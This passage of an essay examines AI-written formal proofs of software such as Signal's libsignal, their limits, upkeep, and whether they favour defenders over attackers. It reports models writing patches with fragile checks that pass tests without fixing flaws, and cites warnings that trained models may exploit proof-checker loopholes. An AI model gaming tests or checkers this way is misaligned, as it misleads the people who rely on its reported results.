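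| Project | Code | Main guarantee | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | 8,700 lines of C | does what its specification requires | 200,000 |
| SymCrypt (2026) | 16,700 lines of Rust | algorithms match their standards | 237,000, with specifications |
| Anthropic and Theorem (2026) | 123 compiled libraries | no crashes from 239 entry points | 180 million |
| DeepMind (2026) | 140,000 compiled instructions | messages and keys stay secure | 6.5 million |

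Anthropic and Theorem could cover so many libraries because "does not crash" means the same thing for all of them, so nobody had to work out what each library was for. But a program can be proved not to crash and still be broken. For example, an image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would pass. Even so, most of the publicly disclosed flaws that Anthropic's scanners found are memory errors, so this guarantee would rule out a large share of them.

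The theorems also describe only a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Most phones, laptops and servers use ARM or Intel-compatible chips and run different builds of the same libraries, which the theorems don't cover.

### Was DeepMind first?

These projects help test DeepMind's claim to be first. In October, Anthropic and Theorem had already published proofs, written by AI agents, about compiled code that people depend on. Those proofs don't cover a protocol, and neither do Microsoft's proofs about SymCrypt. *The Prover Is the Judge* covers whole protocols, but its agents wrote new programs for them that nobody was relying on. *From Specs to Apps* covers the real desktop app, but only recorded runs of it.

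Two other projects come closer. Nasrabadi and colleagues built CryptoBap, which extracts a model of a protocol from its machine code and passes the model to ProVerif and CryptoVerif. They applied it to an implementation of SSH and to WireGuard, a protocol that many virtual private networks use. In *The Secrets Must Not Flow* (2025), Linard Arquint and colleagues verified a key exchange inside a production program of more than 100,000 lines. They proved secrecy and authentication in less than three person-months by isolating the protocol code, about 1% of the program, and showing that the rest could not interfere with it.

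This work makes it hard to defend the statement in DeepMind's blog post that no widely deployed protocol like Signal had ever had its implementation verified, unless "like Signal" is read narrowly. The narrower claim by Chaudhuri and colleagues is easier to defend, but it also depends on how strictly one reads "unmodified" and "widely used". The Signal verification does seem to be the first to connect the secrecy of a conversation to individual processor instructions in a single chain of reasoning, all of it checked by Lean's kernel, for a protocol this complicated. CryptoBap relies on several separate tools to get from machine code to a security result, and an error in any of them could mean that the result doesn't hold for the machine code.

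The dispute matters little to Signal's users, but it affects predictions about whether others can do the same for other software. Several groups, using different models and proof languages, reached related results within about a year. That makes wider success much more likely than if only DeepMind had come close to such a result.

### Software that nobody has specified

Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist, expected in December 2025 that AI would make proofs cheap enough to verify far more software. Kleppmann (2025) also argued in *Prediction* that AI creates a new need for proofs, because he would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it. He added that defining what correct means would then be the hard part. Keles thinks verification has already become more popular, as Kleppmann predicted, and that people now ask what they can prove at all instead of how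 to prove it.

For most software, there is no good way yet to decide what the code should be proved to do. SymCrypt's researchers could copy published standards, and DeepMind's could start from a decade of research on secure messaging. But suppose a calendar app lets someone set a meeting for the 31st of every month. In April, the app could skip the meeting or move it to the 30th. Both are reasonable, and an agent could easily prove that the code does one or the other, but somebody has to choose. An ordinary business program contains thousands of such choices, many of which its programmers made without noticing.

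Even a language as popular as Python lacks a full definition. Its manual covers normal use but few odd cases, so in practice the language is defined by what CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, does. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 translate CPython's functions into Lean line by line and compare each translation with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs. Agents then proved theorems about the translations, and a second agent reviewed each function.

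One of these functions computes how many numbers are in a range. Counting from 0 up to but not including 10 in steps of 3 gives 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the function gets the same answer from the formula

1 + (10 − 1 − 0)/3 = 4.

That is simple enough, but a prover must also show that the code works for numbers close to the largest a computer can store, and when the steps run backward.

By 9 November the project had accepted 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython, with 613,318 lines of Lean, and had produced 418 bug reports. Most of the bugs are small, but about 55 let ordinary code crash Python or corrupt its memory. So a precise description can be worth writing even before anyone uses it to prove an important theorem.

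But a description copied from a program includes the program's mistakes. If CPython computed the wrong length for some range, an accurate copy would compute the same wrong length, and a proof that the two agree would still succeed. Python's developers still have to decide which odd results are bugs and which ones people rely on. AI can help by listing the odd cases, but it can't settle them by reading the code, because the code itself may be wrong.

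This suggests that proofs will spread first to small, widely used programs. In *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, astrangeattractor recommends widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as the safer investments, provided there is a concrete plan for people to adopt the verified code. Cryptographic libraries fit this description, as do programs that read common file formats, where a standard exists and attackers supply the input. The essay recommends other defenses for larger programs, because proofs may not reach them soon.

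### Keeping the proofs up to date

A proof about a program goes out of date when the program changes, and libsignal changes often. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (August 2026) cites version 0.96.3, and DeepMind verified version 0.105.4 in November. If 0.96.3 was current in August, the middle number went up by nine in roughly three months, or about once every ten days, and a team that needed four weeks for each version could not keep up.

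Repairing a proof should take much less time than writing one, but how much less depends on the change. When the seL4 developers added an operation that combined several existing ones, they spent a day designing and programming it and less than a week on the proof. Adding interrupts and new memory management took several months of programming and one and a half to two person-years of proof work, because the new features affected facts that the rest of the proof relied on.

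Good proof automation can keep a proof working after some small code changes. If a programmer replaces (low + high)/2 with low + (high − low)/2, the theorem about ideal integers needs its formula updated, but its one-word proof, `omega`, still works. A proof that spelled out each step of the old argument would fail. AI agents can repair such a proof, and the task suits them because they have the old proof to imitate and Lean reports exactly where it fails.

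The best evidence so far that agents can repair proofs well comes from SymCrypt. Its code and tools changed frequently during the project, and each change could break many proofs. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* reports that agents took over much of the tedious repair work, which also let the researchers rewrite theorems to make them easier to review, even when that meant more proving. This is the team's own account, not a controlled test. Fedorin (2026), in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, treats proof repair as one of the main concerns for anyone designing such a language, along with the gap between a specification and what people want.

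Proofs about machine code are probably harder to repair. A small edit to the Rust source can make the compiler use different registers or move thousands of later instructions to new addresses, even when the program behaves as before. The Rust proofs for untouched functions would remain valid, but many proofs about the compiled file might need to be revisited. DeepMind's agents may have written proofs that tolerate such changes. To test this, someone could give the agents the next ten releases of libsignal and record the computing cost of each, how many hours people spent, and how often a specification had to change.

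The last of these numbers is the most important, because agents can work unsupervised only while the approved specification stays the same. Signal has made few changes of that size. It introduced PQXDH in 2023 and SPQR in 2025, and most releases in between did not change the protocol's security guarantees. If agents could handle those releases cheaply, experts would need to review new specifications only every year or two. Signal would also need to run the full check on every release, without skipping slow modules as Cryspen's project did, and withhold any release that fails.

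## Whether proofs help defenders more than attackers

Attackers use AI models too, and they can choose which part of a system to attack. Proofs that take little work to write will therefore protect people only to the extent that attackers cannot easily switch to attacks the proofs don't rule out.

### The race to find flaws

*You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, an essay by Galois, which sells formal verification, argues that defenders will lose if security becomes a contest between bug-finding models, because an attacker needs only one good flaw while the defender has to find them all. The essay asks whether Mozilla, after its recent run of Firefox fixes, will have to patch another 450 bugs the next month.

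Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe were more hopeful in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). They asked what happens when both sides invest more, and their simple model of software flaws suggested that extra investment helps attackers at first and defenders later. A toy version shows why. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p. The attacker gets in by knowing at least one flaw that the defender has missed, which has the probability

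1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Attacker's chance of getting in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 61.1% |
| 50% | 94.4% |
| 90% | 61.1% |
| 99% | 9.5% |

The danger is greatest when both sides are moderately good at finding flaws. If both search poorly, attackers rarely find anything, and if both search very well, defenders have already repaired nearly everything. The finalists in DARPA's contest together found 77% of the planted flaws. If both sides searched that well, the attacker's chance of finding an unrepaired flaw would be about 86%. Models have improved since then, but nobody has shown that they find 99% of the flaws in ordinary software.

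For the flaws that the theorem excludes, a proof takes the defender's share straight to 100%, skipping the dangerous intermediate range. An attacker then has no chance of using those flaws, however good the attacker's tools are.

The toy model leaves out new code. Suppose a team adds ten flaws a month and its scanner catches nine. One gets through every month, so the flaws never run out while the team keeps programming. Galois is probably right about software that changes quickly, and Garfinkel and Dafoe are probably right about software that no longer changes much. Proofs matter most for software that changes quickly, but they are also hardest to keep up to date there.

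Defenders can also look for flaws before release. While researchers were still drafting TLS 1.3, the protocol that now protects much web traffic, formal verification helped find an attack that would have let someone impersonate a client, as astrangeattractor recounts. The designers only had to change a document, whereas fixing the same mistake after release would have meant patching a great many servers and browsers.

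Having the source code gives a company with private software an advantage over attackers, but libsignal is open source, so attackers can read every line. Signal's engineers are still the only ones who can change the official code and decide when to release it.

Kleppmann's idea of having AI prove the code it writes would make fuller use of that position. If this became normal, new code would stop adding the kinds of flaws that the proofs rule out, and the supply of flaws that Galois worries about would shrink.

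### How well a proof keeps its value

A scan that finds no flaws becomes weaker evidence of security each time someone builds a better scanner. A proof does not lose value in this way, because a better model cannot make a true theorem false, though it might find an attack that the theorem does not rule out.

*Why Lean?* (de Moura, 2026), the slides for the launch of Signal Shot, quotes a warning from the mathematician Terence Tao about reinforcement learning, the training of AI by reward. Tao thinks it is so good at finding backdoors that a proof assistant must not have any, or models will learn to get proofs certified without proving anything. De Moura's answer is to have several independent kernels. July's false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture supports both points, since the official kernel accepted it but an up-to-date copy of nanoda, an independent kernel, would have rejected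 it.

Specifications are an easier target. In *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a LessWrong post, practitioners who have written both good and bad formal code argue that much of the excitement about AI and verification rests on the false idea that formal code cannot be sloppy. An attacker could use a model to search a published specification for harmful behavior that it permits, and then to check whether the program behaves that way. Defenders can and should run the same search first, because a proof that the program meets its specification does not show whether the specification permits harmful behavior.

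Tolmach and Klaus, who write for the verification company Runtime Verification, take a middle position in *The proof is in the spec* (2026). They discuss an experiment by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. He had Claude Opus 5.5 describe one of Anthropic's programming kits in Lean, and a couple of short prompts produced 16 proposed fixes for bugs, some of which depended on the timing of events. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but argue that such an experiment can't yet establish that the code is correct, because choosing the right specification and assumptions is now the hard part. They also suggest using the Lean description to test later versions of the program, which would be useful even if nobody finished a proof.

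Signal's computational theorems assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, and this assumption could also fail. If someone found a fast way to solve one of these problems, the theorems that depend on it being hard would still be true, but they would no longer protect anybody.

### An illustration with 100 components

A simple calculation shows how far partial verification gets a defender. The numbers are invented. Suppose a system has 100 independent components, each with a 5% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can use, and one such flaw anywhere is enough to take over everything. The chance that at least one component has such a flaw is

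1 − 0.95^100 = 99.4%.

Proving a component sound removes it from the calculation.

| Components proved | Chance of at least one usable flaw | Expected number of flawed components |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% | 5 |
| 50 | 92.3% | 2.5 |
| 80 | 64.2% | 1 |
| 95 | 22.6% | 0.25 |
| 99 | 5.0% | 0.05 |

Proving half the system halves the expected number of flawed components, but it barely changes the attacker's chance of finding a flaw or the work it takes. An attacker who skips the proved components still has to examine about 20 of the others, on average, to find a flaw, as long as plenty are left. A public list of proved components even saves the attacker some time.

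Real components are not equally risky, which helps the defender. Suppose ten of them parse files from strangers and have a 30% chance of a usable flaw each, while the other 90 have a 2% chance each. The chance that the system has at least one usable flaw is then 99.5%, about the same as in the first example. Proving the ten risky components lowers it to about 84%, which is still high, whereas proving any ten in the first example would have lowered it only to 99.0%. Choosing the right components reduces the risk more than proving a few dozen extra ones.

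### Isolating a small core

The calculation comes out so badly because a flaw in any component gives the attacker everything. Engineers can change that by isolating the keys. Suppose the keys are in five of the 100 components, and the other 95 can only send requests to those five. A flaw in the 95 no longer exposes the keys directly, so the attacker's chance of stealing them falls to 1 − 0.95^5 = 22.6% before any proofs. If engineers then prove the five, no flaw of the kinds the proofs exclude can expose the keys. Proving five isolated components therefore protects the keys better than proving 95 of 100 components that can all reach one another.

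All this depends on the barrier between the components, so it should be among the first things to prove. The seL4 kernel is such a barrier. In a DARPA program in the 2010s, engineers installed it in Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, an existing helicopter design. Gerwin Klein and colleagues describe the result in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018). Professional attackers started with control of one compartment of the aircraft's computer, which ran ordinary Linux that nobody had proved free of flaws. They could not break out of that compartment to reach the rest of the computer.

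A newer example comes from Linux, which lets users load small programs into its kernel through a mechanism called eBPF, for instance to filter network traffic. A bad program could take over the machine, so a checker inspects each one first, but it rejects some safe programs because it can't prove they are safe. One remedy is to have each program come with a certificate, a detailed argument that it is safe, which a small checker in the kernel verifies step by step. *Keel* (2026) presents a certificate checker with machine-checked proofs that its logic is sound, that it neither leaks memory nor runs into undefined behavior, and that its running time and memory use grow only in proportion to its input. The last guarantee matters because an attacker could otherwise submit a certificate designed to keep the kernel busy.

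Nobody has to trust the person or AI model that produced a certificate, just as nobody has to trust the author of a Lean proof. The researchers also found bugs in the C code of an earlier system, BCF, by comparing it with their specification. They used Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon to help write the checker and its proofs, but they themselves chose the design and the theorems.

A proved core still carries out requests from the rest of the system, so an attacker who takes over a chat app can make the core decrypt messages. Isolation stops the attacker from copying the key, so the attacker loses access when somebody repairs the app. The repair does not restore the secrecy of messages the attacker has already read.

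### Stolen passwords and old software

Many attackers break in without using an unknown flaw. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that attackers first got in with stolen or guessed credentials in 22% of the breaches it examined, and by exploiting vulnerabilities in 20%. Some of those vulnerabilities already had patches. On these figures, flawless software would have blocked the initial entry in about one breach in five. The share may be higher now that AI finds flaws quickly, but the attacks that British officials described in the fall of 2026 still relied on familiar weaknesses.

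Proofs offer a little protection against stolen credentials. De Moura lists Cedar, Amazon's engine for deciding who may do what, among the systems verified in Lean. Such a proof can guarantee that a password opens only what the organization's rules allow, so a thief with a receptionist's password can't open a payroll system that receptionists aren't allowed to use. The engine still can't distinguish the thief from the receptionist, and it will enforce the rules even if they grant too much access.

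Old software is harder to protect. A hospital may keep a scanner for fifteen years, running an operating system that its maker no longer updates, and a proof about this year's version doesn't protect it. A partial answer is to do what the helicopter engineers did and put a verified barrier around software that is left largely unchanged. A hospital could connect its old scanner to the network only through a small, verified gateway that passes images in one fixed format. The scanner would keep its flaws, but fewer people could reach them. Someone would still have to buy and install the gateway, and the organizations with the oldest equipment usually have the least money for that.

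Attackers who find one route closed will also look for another, and how much that helps them depends on how difficult the other routes are. For Signal, the other routes mostly involve attacking individual phones, which is hard to do in bulk. A ransomware gang willing to attack any company can use a stolen password just as well as a software flaw, so removing the flaw might not hinder it at all. Proofs help most when they rule out easy, large-scale attacks.

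### Who gets the proofs

If verification stays expensive, banks and governments may get proofs while small firms go without, and attackers who have given up on banks may target those firms instead. Rontea, a commenter on Schneier's post about Signal, expected the finance, government and defense sectors to pay the closest attention to whether the method becomes affordable.

Much of the software that small firms depend on consists of shared open-source libraries, and one proof of a library can serve all its users, which is a reason to be less pessimistic. Anthropic and Theorem chose 123 such libraries for their proofs of crash-free code. A small business benefits without knowing about Lean, provided its copy of the library matches the version the theorem covers.

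The work may also need fewer people than DeepMind's computing bill suggests. *The Prover Is the Judge*, which Tobias Philipp wrote alone, describes how a supervised AI agent wrote 77,700 lines of security software, including TLS 1.3, and a proof tool checked 49,280 separate conditions. The paper estimates that supervision cost a twentieth to a fortieth as much as verification by hand would have. Critical defects still got past the proofs, so an organization that copies the method also needs people who can test the software.

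Shared libraries are therefore the best place to spend public money. If a government paid to have a common file parser specified and proved correct, it would protect thousands of organizations that could never have paid for this themselves, without having to persuade each one to hire an expert.

### Pairing proof with repair

DeepMind's argument that proofs help defenders pairs them with automatic repair. Its repair agent, CodeMender, fixes flaws in existing code, and AlphaProof Code can prove that chosen guarantees hold. Ganglani (2026), in *DeepMind AlphaProof Code*, mentions both tools together but is wary of the simple account in which they let AI take over security-critical work from end to end.

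CodeMender already uses some logical checking. According to Particle.news' *DeepMind Introduces CodeMender, an Autonomous Agent to Fix Software Vulnerabilities*, it looks for the root cause of a flaw and then tests its patch. It compares the program's behavior before and after the change, fuzzes the patched program, and uses solvers, which decide whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. A second AI model critiques the patch. CodeMender has worked on projects of up to 4.5 million lines. Google began offering it to customers as a managed service in July 2026, according to Poireault's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* (2026).

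Repair needs this much checking because AI models often produce patches that only look right. For *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password company 1Password asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six recent, complicated vulnerabilities. They varied the instructions, the amount of correct information and the workflow, which ranged from a single attempt to repeated attempts with a validator. A patch counted as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing anything else. The researchers had expected the models to fail or add new flaws more than 30% of the time, and the results were worse than that.

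Both models often blocked only some of the routes to a flaw. They also added fragile checks that made the tests pass without fixing the cause. Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that highly automated repair is currently more likely to do harm than to fix a known vulnerability. The sample was only six difficult cases, and the leading labs have since released stronger models. The systems in DARPA's contest did far better, patching most of the planted flaws they found, although the organizers had designed those flaws for a competition. Humans reviewed CodeMender's early patches, while 1Password's warning is about pipelines without human review.

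The overflow in the midpoint formula shows how a patch can pass its tests and still be wrong. Suppose the inputs are never negative and an agent adds one line:

```
mid = (low + high) / 2
if mid < 0 { mid = low }
```

When the program adds 1,000,000,000 and 2,000,000,000, the sum overflows. Half of the result is −647,483,648, which the new line replaces with 1,000,000,000. The program no longer reads outside its list, so it passes a test for the original crash. But the correct midpoint is 1,500,000,000. A search that should halve the list at each step may now advance only one entry at a time, and an attacker could use the delay to keep a server busy.

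A proof would catch this patch only if the specification were strict enough. The patched code's result lies between low and high, so it satisfies the original midpoint theorem. A stricter theorem, that the result equals the exact midpoint rounded down, is false for the patched code, so no prover could prove it. Pairing proof with repair therefore solves the problem of patches that merely pass tests, but only for code whose intended behavior somebody has written down in enough detail. Most programs have no such specification, so for now people have to review their patches.

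### Tools that prove code insecure

DeepMind's agents can also prove that a program is insecure, as they did for the two old bugs that the researchers restored. Such a proof rules out a false alarm, which is what overloaded maintainers need, but it would be just as useful to an attacker. CodeMender has a similar double use. Poireault reports that it confirms flaws by building and running working exploits in isolated environments that the customer controls. Even an unfinished proof can help an attacker, because the case where the prover got stuck may be a flaw.

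AI-written proofs help defenders more than attackers, because defenders benefit whether a proof succeeds or fails, while attackers benefit only when it fails. An attacker who suspects a flaw can try it, so has little use for a proof that it works. Writing specifications and thousands of intermediate theorems is also a slow way to look for a single flaw when ordinary scanners are available.

This argument is weaker for flaws that scanners miss. Anthropic's proofs found bugs that years of fuzzing had missed, so a patient attacker with a large budget, such as an intelligence agency, might think the effort worthwhile. Whoever attempts the proof first then has the advantage, so defenders should go first for widely used libraries. Researchers can also publish proofs of security immediately and hold back proofs of insecurity until users have had time to install a fix. DeepMind's disproofs did not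 need to be held back, because Signal's developers had fixed both bugs long before.

### Memory-safe languages, sandboxes and faster patching

Money and expert time spent on proofs can't go to other defenses, some of which can protect far more software. Memory-safe languages have the best record. Google reports that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and below 20% in 2025. The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share did not fall only because other flaws increased. Google achieved this mainly by writing new code in languages such as Rust, and left most of the old C and C++ in place. Flaws in the old code became rarer as people found and fixed them. This is good evidence for Garfinkel and Dafoe's more hopeful view, because it shows that fewer flaws remain over time when programmers stop adding new ones.

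That change of language has protected more people than any proof about cryptographic secrecy. Rust programmers get memory safety without writing a specification, because the compiler enforces it in ordinary code. Researchers have proved, as astrangeattractor notes, that Rust's rules guarantee memory safety, but they have not proved that the compiler implements those rules correctly. The guarantee also does not cover mistakes in a program's logic.

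Proofs also take less work in a safer language. Bhargavan estimated in his OpenSSL Conference talk that an earlier project to verify TLS components spent 90% of its time proving memory safety for C and assembly, and each component took many years of doctoral students' work. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* likewise says that memory reasoning and unpredictable tools make verification orders of magnitude harder than programming. A team that wants to verify a C library should usually consider moving it to Rust first.

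Sandboxing limits what a program can do after an attacker has taken it over. In the 100-component illustration, suppose engineers put the whole system in a sandbox that an attacker has a 10% chance of escaping. The attacker needs both a flaw and an escape, so the chance of reaching the rest of the computer is 0.994 × 0.10, or about 10%. That is less than half of the 22.6% that remained after proving 95 components. The 10% chance of escape is invented, and a determined attacker may do better. But most systems already include sandboxing tools, and sandboxing doesn't require anyone to specify what each component should do. Proofs are a natural way to improve the sandbox itself, since it is small and everything inside depends on it.

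Andrew Lohn and Krystal Jackson of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) built mathematical models of attack and defense in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (2022). They found that automating exploit writing would help attackers more than automating patch writing would help defenders, and that installing patches faster could matter more than either. Lohn's CSET report *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) treats hardening software as only one of several ways AI could shift the balance between attackers and defenders. Others include changes in attackers' incentives and in digital systems themselves.

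Lohn and Jackson's result is a reason for an organization that takes two months to install updates not to spend its next dollar on proofs. It should first install updates faster, and use two-step login so that a stolen password is not enough to get in. Proofs make more sense for developers of widely used software, particularly small programs that handle keys or separate one part of a system from another. De Moura, who would go further, discusses a fully verified software stack in an interview with Lorica (2026), *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* Each layer of such a stack would rest on proofs about the one below. Until one exists, even Signal needs to deliver updates quickly, because a flaw in an unproved layer can appear at any time and the proofs will not shorten the wait for a fix.
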